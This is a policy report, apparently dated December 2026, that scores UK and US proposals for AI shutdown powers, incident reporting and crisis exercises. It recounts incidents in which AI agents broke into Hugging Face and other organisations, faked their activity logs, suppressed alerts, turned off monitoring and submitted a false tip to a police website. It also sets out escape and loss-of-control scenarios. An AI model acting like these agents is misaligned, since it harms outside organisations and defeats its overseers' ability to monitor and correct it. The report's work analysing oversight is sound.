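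The larger problem is that the amendment would probably not have covered an unreleased model. It applies to AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, which it defines as systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, wrote on X that the power would help if someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. But under the amendment's definitions, a minister could not have ordered a shutdown until the developer had offered the system to users, which never happens in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario.

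On 3 June the House had not considered Sobel's amendment. The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June, after three votes on amendments. The first two that Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) describes dealt with other subjects, and MPs rejected a proposed strategy on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77. It is unconfirmed whether Sobel's amendment was the third, but it did not become part of the bill.

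### "Britain cannot simply turn AI off"

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the Lords in September 2026. According to LBC, his amendment would have given the state a legal mechanism to intervene when a model malfunctions. He argued that the government lacked a clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown and called his proposal "a necessary emergency kill switch". By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and two Anthropic researchers had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone.

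The government refused within weeks. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, adding that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson said companies were responsible for developing their products safely. Officials were considering whether the most serious risks needed "further targeted interventions", which would have to be proportionate.

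The government's reason is convincing for much of frontier AI, because a British minister cannot shut down a data centre in Virginia. But either amendment could have been useful without stopping AI everywhere. If criminals were attacking hospitals with a model running in Slough, turning it off could end that attack, even if they later moved to another country.

A better objection is that a shutdown may itself do serious damage. A minister told the Lords on 14 July that data centres hold everything from NHS patient records to financial systems, according to Hansard. An order to close one could therefore take offline the hospitals it was meant to protect. Sobel gave ministers the option of shutting down only the AI system, but he did not require a fallback for organisations that depended on it. The lack of a fallback was the second half of the gap PauseAI had identified.

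From the start, the Cyber Bill also included a power for ministers to direct regulated organisations to take specific and proportionate steps when a cyber threat endangers national security. Those organisations include larger data centres, so a minister might try to make one disconnect a dangerous AI system. That would stretch a power written to protect networks from attack, and an operator could argue that it did not apply. Clement-Jones was therefore right that the government had no *clear* power to order a shutdown, although it may have had more power than the debate suggested.

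The refusal also left the government's position partly open. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously endangered national security. CLTR had proposed much the same in 2025. Five weeks after the report, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". It is unconfirmed whether work on access restrictions continued, so this proposal has no score yet.

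Other peers wanted to give officials more power. In an amendment paper published by UK Parliament, Clement-Jones proposed standards, inspection and enforcement powers for AISI. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to give the institute statutory powers. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend new sectors for regulation as threats emerged. The government opposed the single regulator, according to Mondaq.

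Ministers were willing to intervene elsewhere in the same bill. The new department proposed 64 amendments, and Lord Holmes complained that some could force companies to get Cabinet Office clearance before signing technology contracts. These companies would be British buyers, which a minister can regulate much more easily than a developer in California.

### The government's clause on AI agents

On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider strengthening the Cyber Bill against AI risks, including loss of control. It said ministers would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had also begun working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the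 emergencies governments usually plan for.

In a speech the same day, Narayan said a major cyber attack on Britain, similar to a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems, was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). He advised companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, the same restriction that New York had briefly put into law.

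The government put forward its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it was meant to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Commentators disagreed sharply about how far the new clause went.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as a sweeping power over AI companies anywhere in the world. She wrote that the government would have very broad discretion to inspect companies and test their platforms, and could make developers test their own models and punish those that refused. The bill would cover foreign developers through its rules on suppliers. For example, if an energy company used a model, a regulator might designate the model's developer as a critical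 supplier.

Miller, in *Cyber security*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He described the clause as letting the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. Miller is chief technology officer of HelmGuard, an AI security company, so he has a commercial interest in closer monitoring of agents, but he gave a good example of what the clause would miss.

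HelmGuard had found its own agents changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and installing unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences blocked it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, so a person checking only the final result would probably have missed them. The attempt to fetch secrets caused no incident, so reporting it would have been voluntary under the bill.

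The wording Miller quotes and the government's stated purpose both support his reading of the trigger. Officials can use the power only after something goes wrong, and its purpose is to help them learn from what happened. Neither commentator describes a power to stop a model. Inspections and tests like those Smith describes could be quite intrusive, but they are also ordinary ways to investigate an incident.

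Smith is more persuasive about discretion, because the clause leaves much of the detail to regulations, which Parliament can usually only accept or reject as a whole. But her claim about foreign companies depends on a regulator designating them. The regulator would first have to show that losing the supplier would probably cause significant disruption in Britain, so a developer would not qualify just by having some British customers.

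Smith also fears that more regulation would delay Britain's access to new models, which it needs for cyber defence. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. Those figures cover releases under existing rules, so they do not measure the effect of the new clause. According to Miller and the government's summary, the clause would not require official approval for a release, but a cautious developer might still delay one until the regulations were clear.

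Her complaint about scrutiny has held up fairly well. She warned on 24 October that the following Monday would probably be the only real chance to examine the clause. The Commons did debate it about a month later, but when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her, according to Miller. His answer did not make it very clear what would trigger the clause.

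### Five emergencies under the two clauses

These hypothetical examples illustrate the differences between Sobel's amendment and the government's clause. In each, the harm is large enough to meet Sobel's test of catastrophic risk unless someone prevents it.

| Event | Could a minister order a shutdown under Sobel's amendment? | Would the government's clause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a public model in a British data centre to disable hospitals across a region | Yes | Probably not, since people are controlling the model |
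| A water company's AI agent, running in a British data centre, cuts off a city without being told to | Yes | Yes, to gather information afterwards |
| The water company's agent tries to cut off the city, but a safeguard stops it | No | No; the company can report voluntarily |
| An unreleased model escapes from its developer's British data centre and disables a hospital network | Probably not, since nobody outside the company can use the model | Probably, but how far it reaches the developer is unclear |
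| An AI agent running in an American data centre gets out of control and disables British hospitals | No useful order: the data centre is abroad | Probably, though a foreign developer might refuse to answer |

Neither clause covers the blocked attempt, which is the least harmful of the five cases to learn from. The criminals' attack on the hospital would still trigger the bill's ordinary 24-hour reporting duty, so officials would hear about it, but they would have no clear power to make the data centre turn the model off.

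The unreleased model is the hardest case for both. A developer in Britain would come under the data centre rules only if its site was large enough, and might not be a critical supplier if it had not sold the model to anyone. The hospital would have to report the attack, and investigators would then have to trace it to a company that had no duty to tell them.

### Royal Assent and the regulations

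A bill that starts in the Commons goes back there if the Lords change it, and both Houses must agree on the same text before it can receive Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. The Cyber Bill reached the Lords on 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament. In November the Commons was considering it again, now with the clause on AI agents.

The bill had probably not become law by about 1 December, the day after Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, because IT Pro still called it "upcoming" then. Whether it had received Royal Assent by 4 December is unconfirmed, so the clause scores "formally proposed, pending".

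After Royal Assent, ministers would still have to consult industry and make regulations setting out the detail of the clause before the AI measures could work. Regulations must also specify what critical suppliers have to do and which incidents they must report. Until then, an AI developer would struggle to find out whether the act applied to it and what information it should keep.

The October amendments also limit Britain's information sharing under the regime to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Telecompaper. Britain could therefore quickly warn the United States, where most of the relevant companies are. Japan, South Korea and China are not on the list, so Britain would have to warn them through some other channel.

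### The superintelligence bill and two committees

Sobel has also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill. Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, was due on Friday 13 November 2026. The Commons works through a list of private members' bills on such Fridays, and bills far down the list often get no debate. Whether MPs reached this one is unconfirmed.

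Two parliamentary committees want legislation that goes further than the Cyber Bill. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A comprehensive bill could cover discrimination and surveillance as well as emergencies. But Kyle's decision to widen his own bill helped delay it by at least a year, so emergency measures might pass sooner in a separate bill.

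The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused more on enforcement in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, a month after the government proposed its clause. Once the regulations exist, the clause might help AISI learn about incidents after they happen, but it still wouldn't require anyone to act when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

The separate regulator that the committee proposed might be able to stop a dangerous release, which makes it the closest official proposal to a power to halt releases since the government's refusal in September. It would also be slower and more predictable than Sobel's emergency order, because ministers would set the limits before a crisis. By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, so ministers have until about 18 January 2027.

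Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to IT Pro, its aims include being able to step in when AI goes wrong, quick reporting of incidents by developers, and independent checks on how developers manage risks. In Britain, he has so far declined to adopt a clear power to step in and has left the reporting of near misses voluntary.

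An international agreement would reach companies that a British law cannot. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reported that Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who had cosponsored Sobel's amendment, welcomed the plan because AI systems "do not respect national borders". The government gave essentially the same reason for refusing a British kill switch. But Britain would still need a domestic law to enforce whatever the G20 agreed. It would also have a stronger case for quick reporting by developers everywhere if it already required this at home.

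### Scores on 4 December 2026

The promised AI bill counts as formally proposed because it appeared in the King's Speech, although ministers never published a text. For measures in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, "pending" means Royal Assent is unconfirmed.

| Measure | Function | Highest point reached | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised AI bill, with binding testing agreements | Monitoring | Formally proposed | Lapsed |
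| Sobel: emergency shutdown orders | Halting authority | Refused | None |
| Sobel: shutdown equipment and exercises for data centres | Coordination | Formally proposed | Lapsed |
| Clement-Jones: emergency shutdown power | Halting authority | Refused | None |
| Statutory powers for AISI in the Cyber Bill | Monitoring | Formally proposed | Unconfirmed |
| Birt: single Office for Cyber Resilience | Coordination | Refused | None |
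| Cyber Bill: national security directions to regulated organisations | Halting authority, at most in part | Formally proposed | Pending |
| Cyber Bill: reports of serious cyber attacks within 24 hours | Incident reporting | Formally proposed | Pending |
| Cyber Bill: information about incidents involving AI agents | Incident reporting | Formally proposed | Pending; regulations needed |
| Compulsory reporting of AI near misses | Incident reporting | Formally proposed | Pending; reports voluntary for now |
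| Response plans for incidents involving AI agents | Coordination | Ordered by the executive | Not yet in force |
| AI minister at the Cabinet table | Coordination | Ordered by the executive | In force |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Coordination | Ordered by the executive | In force; first meeting unconfirmed |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Unconfirmed | Formally proposed | Unconfirmed |
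| Human rights committee: comprehensive AI bill and single regulator | Monitoring | Formally proposed | Pending |
| *Guardrails for growth*: regulator to enforce limits on risk | Halting authority | Formally proposed | Pending; reply due in January 2027 |
| "Manchester Compact" at the G20 | Coordination | Formally proposed | Pending |

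## What the incidents of 2026 tested

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. The attack was the first serious test of the American reporting rules and voluntary arrangements, which seem to have contributed little to the response. Hugging Face caught the attack, and OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible and decided which work to stop. California had the only state reporting law in force, and a state official said it did not apply.

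### The Hugging Face breach

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports the notice to law enforcement.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who took it | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Saw agents using the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI | None known |
| 27 June | Investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop | OpenAI's on-call staff | None known |
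| 5 July | Found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut the service down | OpenAI's incident responders | None known |
| 7 July | Resumed cyber tests | OpenAI | None |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI's agents | |
| 16 July | Disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement | Hugging Face | Unconfirmed |
| 20 July | Linked the attack to its own agents, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests involved | OpenAI | None known |
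| 21 July | Told the public | OpenAI | None under California's law, according to the state |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved | OpenAI | None known |

The first known notice to any authority came from the victim, Hugging Face. It knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was, so it could not have told officials that a leading developer had lost control of a model. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI told any government before it told the public.

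OpenAI disclosed the breach within a day of recognising its agents' role, but the longer delay came before then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

A duty to report near misses might have alerted officials to the problem in time. If the 5 July discovery had been reportable, the deadlines in the various laws and proposals would have fallen as follows.

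| Deadline | Report due | Compared with the attack of 11–13 July |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, from the academic proposal of 2025 | 6 July | Five days before it began |
| 48 hours, proposed in California in November 2026 | 7 July | Four days before |
| 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois from 2027 | 8 July | Three days before |
| 15 days, as in California's SB 53 | 20 July | A week after it ended |

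A timely report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's incident response leaders did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating with one another, so an early report would probably have understated the danger. Officials would also have needed someone able to interpret the report and a reason to question the company's decision to resume testing.

### Why California did not require a report

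On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's categories require a kind of harm that the breach had not caused, which left only the category for deception.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through that category in July and found each part uncertain. The agents had broken their restrictions, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. The test was meant to measure hacking skills, so it was arguably not "designed to elicit" deception. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the breach had caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

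More evidence of deception emerged after Snow's testimony, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an analysis of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case for a report, although the question of catastrophic risk remains. The emergency office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. It is unconfirmed whether the office reconsidered this breach in light of the logs.

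State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolved. On 22 August OpenAI asked for a stronger law that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

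Some reports called this a reversal by a company that had fought SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more careful, noting that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom warned against fragmented regulation without naming the bill.

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that federal rules don't require companies to report on internal models or incidents either.

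### What the state has received

It is unconfirmed whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53, or whether the emergency office has published anything about such filings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The office's first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also expressed doubt at the August hearing, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The reporting duty did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, according to Mission Local, so a lack of reports would not prove that companies were breaking the law.

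The office may have learned something from the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers regularly submit. Companies can submit these confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. OpenAI's main model in the breach was an internal research prototype, but a company could argue that testing a prototype is different from using it, and the law requires a summary of whatever assessment the company has made.

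In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. By that standard the law made a poor start in the summer, because the public evidence came from OpenAI, its victims and the investigators it let in. Even a valid report might have added little, since Arnold and Llerena found that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

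### Australia, Anthropic and AISI's own tests

In June, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later according to AI Central's opinion blog *Profitable Panic*. It is unconfirmed when OpenAI discovered the access, so the company may have been unaware of it for much of that time. No American reporting law would clearly have shortened the delay. SB 53 requires reports to Californian officials, and access to private files that injures nobody is not reportable unless it meets the law's deception test.

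Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The earliest incident was in April, according to Anadolu Agency, so the public learned of it at least three months later. The dates when Anthropic discovered the incidents and first told any government are unconfirmed.

In a smaller case with clearer dates, an Anthropic model submitted a made-up tip about a murder to a Philadelphia website for unsolved cases in July. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. According to AI Central, the city sharply criticised the gap of about two months, but only nine days of it came after the discovery. A shorter reporting deadline would have cut only those nine days, and reducing the rest would have required better monitoring.

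Also in late July, AI agents took unauthorised actions during tests that Britain's AISI was running. As the government body running the tests, AISI did not depend on a company to tell it that something had gone wrong. It is unconfirmed when AISI told ministers, but by August the AI minister was discussing the agents' behaviour publicly.

### Who stopped the work

OpenAI presents the halts in July as part of its own response to the breach. In August it also said it had paused some internal work on Astra, its next model, until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). The company slowed training while it checked its safeguards, according to an update on 18 August reported by Diario TI. After another escape on 20 September, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to safety monitoring, according to AI Central. Its products kept running, and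 Mark Chen, a senior executive, said the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot" by falling far behind.

It is unconfirmed whether any American or British authority ordered a halt in response to these incidents. The US government had already restricted models without a special AI law, using export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Those actions affected who could get a model, but the main model in the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, so delaying its release would have had no effect.

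A company's decision to pause can take effect within hours and needs no proof that would satisfy a court. The company also decides what counts as a pause and when it ends. In its later lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI detected the 20 September escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

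OpenAI's response in July had a similar problem. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the breach. On 29 July they shut down another version they had since found running. An official with the power to order a shutdown would have depended on the same staff to find every copy, and might reasonably have believed after three days that the shutdown was complete.

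### Investigations after the breach

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack ended. He sued under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants court orders requiring OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices. If he wins, a judge could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which no official can do under SB 53.

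The fines are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000. It might instead count misleading statements to the public, which could make the total much higher.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were the company's own reports and "not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks". Even so, the public knew of at most about a third of them. The state seems to have obtained a fuller count from less than two months of investigation than from ten and a half months of its reporting law.

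California alleges that OpenAI did not give it the details and answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the state (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

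Federal oversight has produced less so far. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. Members of Congress had demanded key records from the company "to little avail", according to Mission Local. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have since introduced an AI Agent Accountability Act, according to AI Central.

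Inquiries like these can establish what happened and may deter other companies from hiding incidents, but they come months after the attack has ended, too late to help anyone contain it.

The outside researchers had more technical access but a much narrower task. Fortune (2026) says OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the warnings in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. The best independent study therefore does not explain why staff who saw the warnings let the tests continue, which is the question most relevant to preparedness.

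A failure rate estimated from a handful of reported cases could be too high or too low. AI Central argues that the headlines exaggerate the danger, because journalists report rare failures and ignore all the times AI systems work normally. The 80 incidents suggest that the published record is also missing failures, and companies can report only those they notice. Bonta pointed to OpenAI's own finding that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

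### California's second look at shutdown powers

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safeguards for the most powerful AI systems, but his order created no new duties for companies. Anthropic and OpenAI sent him different proposals for halting a dangerous system, described in the Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Anthropic would let the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development once an independent assessment had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when necessary. It warned that no single button would work for every system, and that a developer cannot always disable copies of a public model that other people are running.

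The recommendations Newsom published on 18 November go further. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that they would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would also have to show that they could shut down their models, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a milder shutdown requirement.

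The new power would probably not have changed much in July. OpenAI did not refuse to act once it understood what had happened, and before that the state did not know it had any reason to issue an order. The wider reporting duty would be more useful than the new power, provided it covered events like the one OpenAI found on 5 July.

The experts also suggested that the state, rather than the companies, might assign auditors. A METR employee had told a state hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Newsom has already signed two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

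The rest needs legislation. Legislators do not return until 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January.

### Crisis exercises

Exercises can test responses to an emergency that has not happened yet. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour exercise, participants played the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

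In the first half, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. They had to recommend a response in each half.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
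|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Only 17 of the 50 participants had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last run. RAND does not list Homeland Security, which contains CISA, among the departments that participants came from. The findings are therefore better evidence of what a group of informed people thought they would need than of how the agencies that respond to cyberattacks would behave.

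Participants' preferred response depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not do both, but they found steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

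Participants in every run wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed the cooperation of the companies that built and ran them. In two runs, they also worried that a government requirement for shutdown switches in many products could harm security and civil rights. They wanted a detailed response plan, the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and backup systems for essential services.

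The July breach was a mild version of the first half of the exercise. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, nobody had publicly or privately connected the attack to OpenAI. The two companies then made the connection by comparing stolen credentials and other evidence. This supports the participants' view that officials would depend on companies for information, but it doesn't show that a government could identify a rogue agent if the company that built it stayed silent or did not know.

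Governments have also held some exercises. In June 2024 CISA led a tabletop exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. A second exercise followed that year, and both informed a voluntary playbook on sharing information, published in January 2025. The exercises dealt mainly with the security of AI systems, which is closer to ordinary cyber defence than to RAND's scenario. It is unconfirmed whether either government has since rehearsed a loss of control.

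RAND's runs of the exercise took place before SB 53, the June 2026 order or the Super Intelligence Force existed, so they could not test them. The designers also emphasised loss of control and revealed the culprit halfway through. Another scenario, such as the theft of a model's weights, might have produced a different list of needs. No exercise of this kind can show how likely its scenario is, or whether a shutdown that participants agree on would work.

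### Scores on 4 December 2026

Newsom's recommendations count as formal proposals, although no legislator has yet put them into a bill. The lawsuit and the federal inquiries have no entries because they concern past events and rely on existing powers.

| Measure | Function | Highest point reached | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: state power to order an emergency shutdown | Halting authority | Formally proposed | Pending |
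| California: proof that developers can shut models down | Halting authority | Formally proposed | Pending |
| California: incident reports within 48 hours | Incident reporting | Formally proposed | Pending |
| SB 813: framework for independent assessors | Monitoring | Enacted in law | Start date unconfirmed |
| AB 1405: register of AI auditors | Monitoring | Enacted in law | Start date unconfirmed |
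| AI Agent Accountability Act | Unconfirmed | Formally proposed | Pending |
| CISA's exercises on AI security incidents | Coordination | Ordered by the executive | Held in 2024; later exercises unconfirmed |

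## Why narrow measures and sweeping powers fared differently

By 4 December 2026, three US states had enacted duties to report AI incidents, but neither the US federal government nor the UK government had enacted a new power to halt an AI system. The reporting duties are narrower than the halting powers, and they give officials information without letting them stop anything. Either difference could explain the result, so it does not show that proposals succeeded or failed because of their scope.

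### Breadth and stopping

Some narrow measures restrict what a company may do, and some sweeping ones mainly inform officials. These cases help to distinguish the effect of a measure's breadth from the effect of its power to stop companies from doing something.

| Measure | Breadth | What it provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: incident reports | Narrow | Information | In force |
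| Biden's reporting duty | Narrow | Information | Revoked |
| Defense Production Act: power to demand information | Sweeping | Information | Enacted in 1950 and renewed many times |
| SB 1047: shutdown capability | Narrow | A means of stopping | Vetoed |
| New York's RAISE Act: bar on dangerous releases | Defined companies, vague test | A stop, through the courts | Enacted, then repealed |
| Sobel's shutdown orders | Defined trigger, drastic remedy | A stop | Refused |
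| Cyber Bill: national security directions | Sweeping | Information and some stops | Pending, with government support |
| EU power to restrict a model's sale | Sweeping | A stop to sales | In force |

The RAISE Act is the best American evidence that requiring companies to stop something makes a measure harder to adopt, apart from how broad the measure is. Governor Hochul negotiated the removal of the act's bar on release but kept a reduced version of its reporting duty. The two provisions were not quite equally broad, though, because the bar depended on an "unreasonable" risk that nobody had defined. SB 1047 is weaker evidence because Newsom vetoed the whole bill and did not single out its shutdown requirement.

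The Cyber Bill's national security directions are the most useful example of a broad power. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43*, the Conservative shadow minister Ben Spencer explains that a direction can cover how an organisation manages its systems, what information it hands over and which goods or services it must remove or modify. Ministers can withhold their reasons and skip consultation on national security grounds. The trade body ADS adds, in *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, that ministers could require organisations to isolate high-risk systems that support essential services.

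Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could examine the directions even when ministers had redacted them. The minister said yes, and Spencer raised the subject again at a later committee sitting, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). The power stayed in the bill. British ministers were therefore willing to take a sweeping power, even one that could disconnect a machine. However, that power applies to regulated organisations such as water companies and their suppliers, whereas Sobel's amendment was about shutting down AI.

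### Seven explanations and what they predict

The most obvious explanation is the burden on companies. A company that has to send a report can keep working, while one that has to stop may lose months of progress and will lobby hard to avoid it. Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials generally prefer small changes to existing policy, partly because nobody can foresee the effects of large ones. If the burden on companies determines which measures governments adopt, a bill should pass once its sponsors remove what companies object to, and measures that burden companies only slightly should be safe.

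Experts held a similar view before most of these laws passed. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 American specialists over three rounds in January and February 2025. Of 11 kinds of measure, the specialists considered voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government-imposed restrictions the least.

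Another explanation is that a proposal needs a bill that is already before the legislature. John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period in which a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics coincide. Passing a new bill can take longer than the window lasts, but ministers can draft an amendment in days. The same idea should therefore do better as an amendment to a bill that the government already intends to pass.

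How precisely a measure defines its trigger may also affect whether it is adopted. Legislators can list the events that a company must report, but to grant an emergency power they must trust an official to recognise an emergency. If this explanation is right, measures with the most exact triggers should be the most likely to be adopted.

Limited jurisdiction would favour powers to gather information over powers to halt AI systems, at least in Britain. A British regulator can put questions to an American developer through the developer's British customers, but it cannot shut down a data centre in Virginia. Halting powers should therefore appear in the countries where developers are based.

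A change of government can also undo a measure that nobody strongly opposed. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), a study of American executive orders from 1937 to 2013, found that an order's original features and later political conditions both affected how long it lasted. The simplest prediction is that orders disappear when the other party wins the presidency, while statutes survive.

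Public incidents could have the opposite effect, by showing the harm that inaction can cause. Thomas Birkland called these "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). If they drive adoption, we would expect governments to adopt new measures soon after serious incidents, and more demanding measures after worse ones.

Finally, governments may refuse new powers because they believe their existing ones are enough. If so, we would expect them to cite existing emergency law when they refuse, and to use it when something goes wrong.

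### What existing emergency law could do

Three laws come up most often in this argument. None mentions AI models.

| Law | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | Demand information from industry; put government orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence | Clearly authorise an order to stop training or withdraw a model |
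| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | Block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Deal with a threat that arises mainly inside the United States |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) | Let ministers make temporary emergency regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament | Make companies prepare in normal times, or reach a data centre abroad |

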